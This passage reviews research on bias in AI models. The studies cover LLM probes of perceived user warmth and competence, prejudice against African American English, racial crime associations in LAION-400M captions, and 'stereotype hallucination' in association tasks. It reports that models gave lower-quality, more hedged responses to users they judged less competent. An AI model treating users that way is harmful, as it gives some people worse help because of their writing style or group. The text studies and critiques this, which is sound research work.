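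The models' own reports were much less reliable. When a prompt asked for the model's impression of "me", the answer matched the trait behind the message only 48 to 57% of the time, because the models nearly always gave a positive answer. Asking about "the author" instead raised accuracy to between 60 and 81%.

Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to 2,000 messages from real users, and a larger Llama model rated the quality of the responses. As the warmth probe's output went from 0 to 1, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, depending on the model. For competence, the factor was 1.4 to 2.5. Hedging words were 50 to 69% less common in responses to messages at the high end of the competence scale than at the low end.

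The probes predict behaviour, but they may not measure what causes it. A vague or garbled question is harder to answer, so it could get a hedged, lower-quality response even if the model formed no impression of the writer. The analysis controlled only for message and response length. A more direct test would be to keep the message the same, steer the model's activations along the competence direction, and count the hedges in the responses.

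The probes also gave lower scores to tweets in African American English, especially for competence. This held for pairs of texts with matching content, so topic doesn't explain it, but spelling and informality might. When a model wrote a message from an "unintelligent" user, it used spellings like "computors", and words such as "gonna" and "aight" were typical of its low-competence messages. A probe that learned these cues would unfairly give low scores to many speakers of the dialect, but it would be associating incompetence with a style of writing, and with race only through that style. Comparing the dialect with equally informal writing by other people would help to separate the effects of style and race.

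### Where the associations come from

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learn their dialect prejudice from web text, which includes parodies of African American English. Developers filter out openly racist text and train models not to produce it, but they rarely look for subtler prejudice. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't examine the training data.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did so for models that connect images with text. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race or ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in the images. They then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection.

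| Apparent group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Men's share rose by 57%. These are relative changes, so they don't show which group appears most often. White people outnumbered Black people about four to one in the collection, which implies a ratio of roughly two to one (4 × 0.78 / 1.51) among images with crime words.

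A crime word in a caption does not mean that the person in the image committed a crime, since they could be a victim, a lawyer or an actor. The labels reflect how a classifier categorized people's appearance, not how they identify themselves. Human annotators agreed with the classifier about race and ethnicity almost as often as they agreed with each other, but neither rate was especially high.

To see whether such patterns carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues counted how often words like "sailor" appeared with images of men and of women. They compared these counts with gender bias in CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. A straight line through the data explained roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias across words. The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images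 of non-White people.

The captions link some racial groups with crime, and the gender associations in the captions predict those in the models. These findings don't show that the crime captions gave a model a racial stereotype, let alone that a text-only model such as Llama learned one in the same way. A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, but with the crime captions rebalanced across groups for one of them.

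Models can also produce stereotypes about things that their training data probably never linked with the groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and two models inkblots and abstract paintings. Participants either said what an image brought to mind (direct interpretation) or predicted what members of two groups would say, such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats. For direct interpretations, the researchers told the models to answer as a member of a group. The table shows how often a classifier correctly identified the group from the answers. The ranges cover five pairs of groups and two classifiers, and 50% is chance.

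| | Direct interpretations | Predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46–60% | 57–79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51–83% | 71–100% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 56–84% | 72–97% |

People from different groups saw much the same variety of things. They exaggerated the differences between groups when they made predictions, but their predictions remained varied. The models' predictions were narrower and mostly easier to classify, and their content had little to do with what members of the groups had said. Zhao and colleagues call this *stereotype hallucination*.

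The same two models served as the classifiers, so the high scores may partly reflect stereotypes the models share. People might find human predictions easier to classify than the models did. The models also answered each prompt 80 times, while the human answers came from hundreds of different people, which would by itself make the models' answers less varied. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a person's answers for three images and asked it to predict the fourth, its answers became more varied, but still less varied than people's.

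The study didn't test race or crime. It also asked the models to predict what groups would say, so it concerns what the models have learned about groups more than how they would treat a person. But it suggests that a model can extend a stereotype to a new subject, and counting how often words occur together in the training data wouldn't fully predict the result.

### From the data to a person

Even a perfect match between a model's association and its training data would explain only how the model learned the association. Published text about a group can differ greatly from the group's behavior. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each include 100 thieves, and newspapers report on 30 thieves from the first group and 10 from the second. A model trained on those reports would link the first group with theft three times as often, although the groups are equally likely to steal. Court and hospital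 records have a similar problem, because they depend on whom the police stop and what doctors choose to write down.

Even an accurate figure for a group would be weak evidence about one member. If 2% of one group and 1% of another had stolen something, the first group's rate would be double the second's, but anyone who assumed that a member of the first group was a thief would be wrong 98% of the time. For the missing phone, footage of the desk would be far more informative than either rate.

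Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that gender associations in word vectors matched the share of women in American occupations very closely, so an association can describe a workforce accurately. That is no reason to think that a particular man who applies for a nursing job would be worse at it. Using a group's rate against someone would also hold that person responsible for what other people did.
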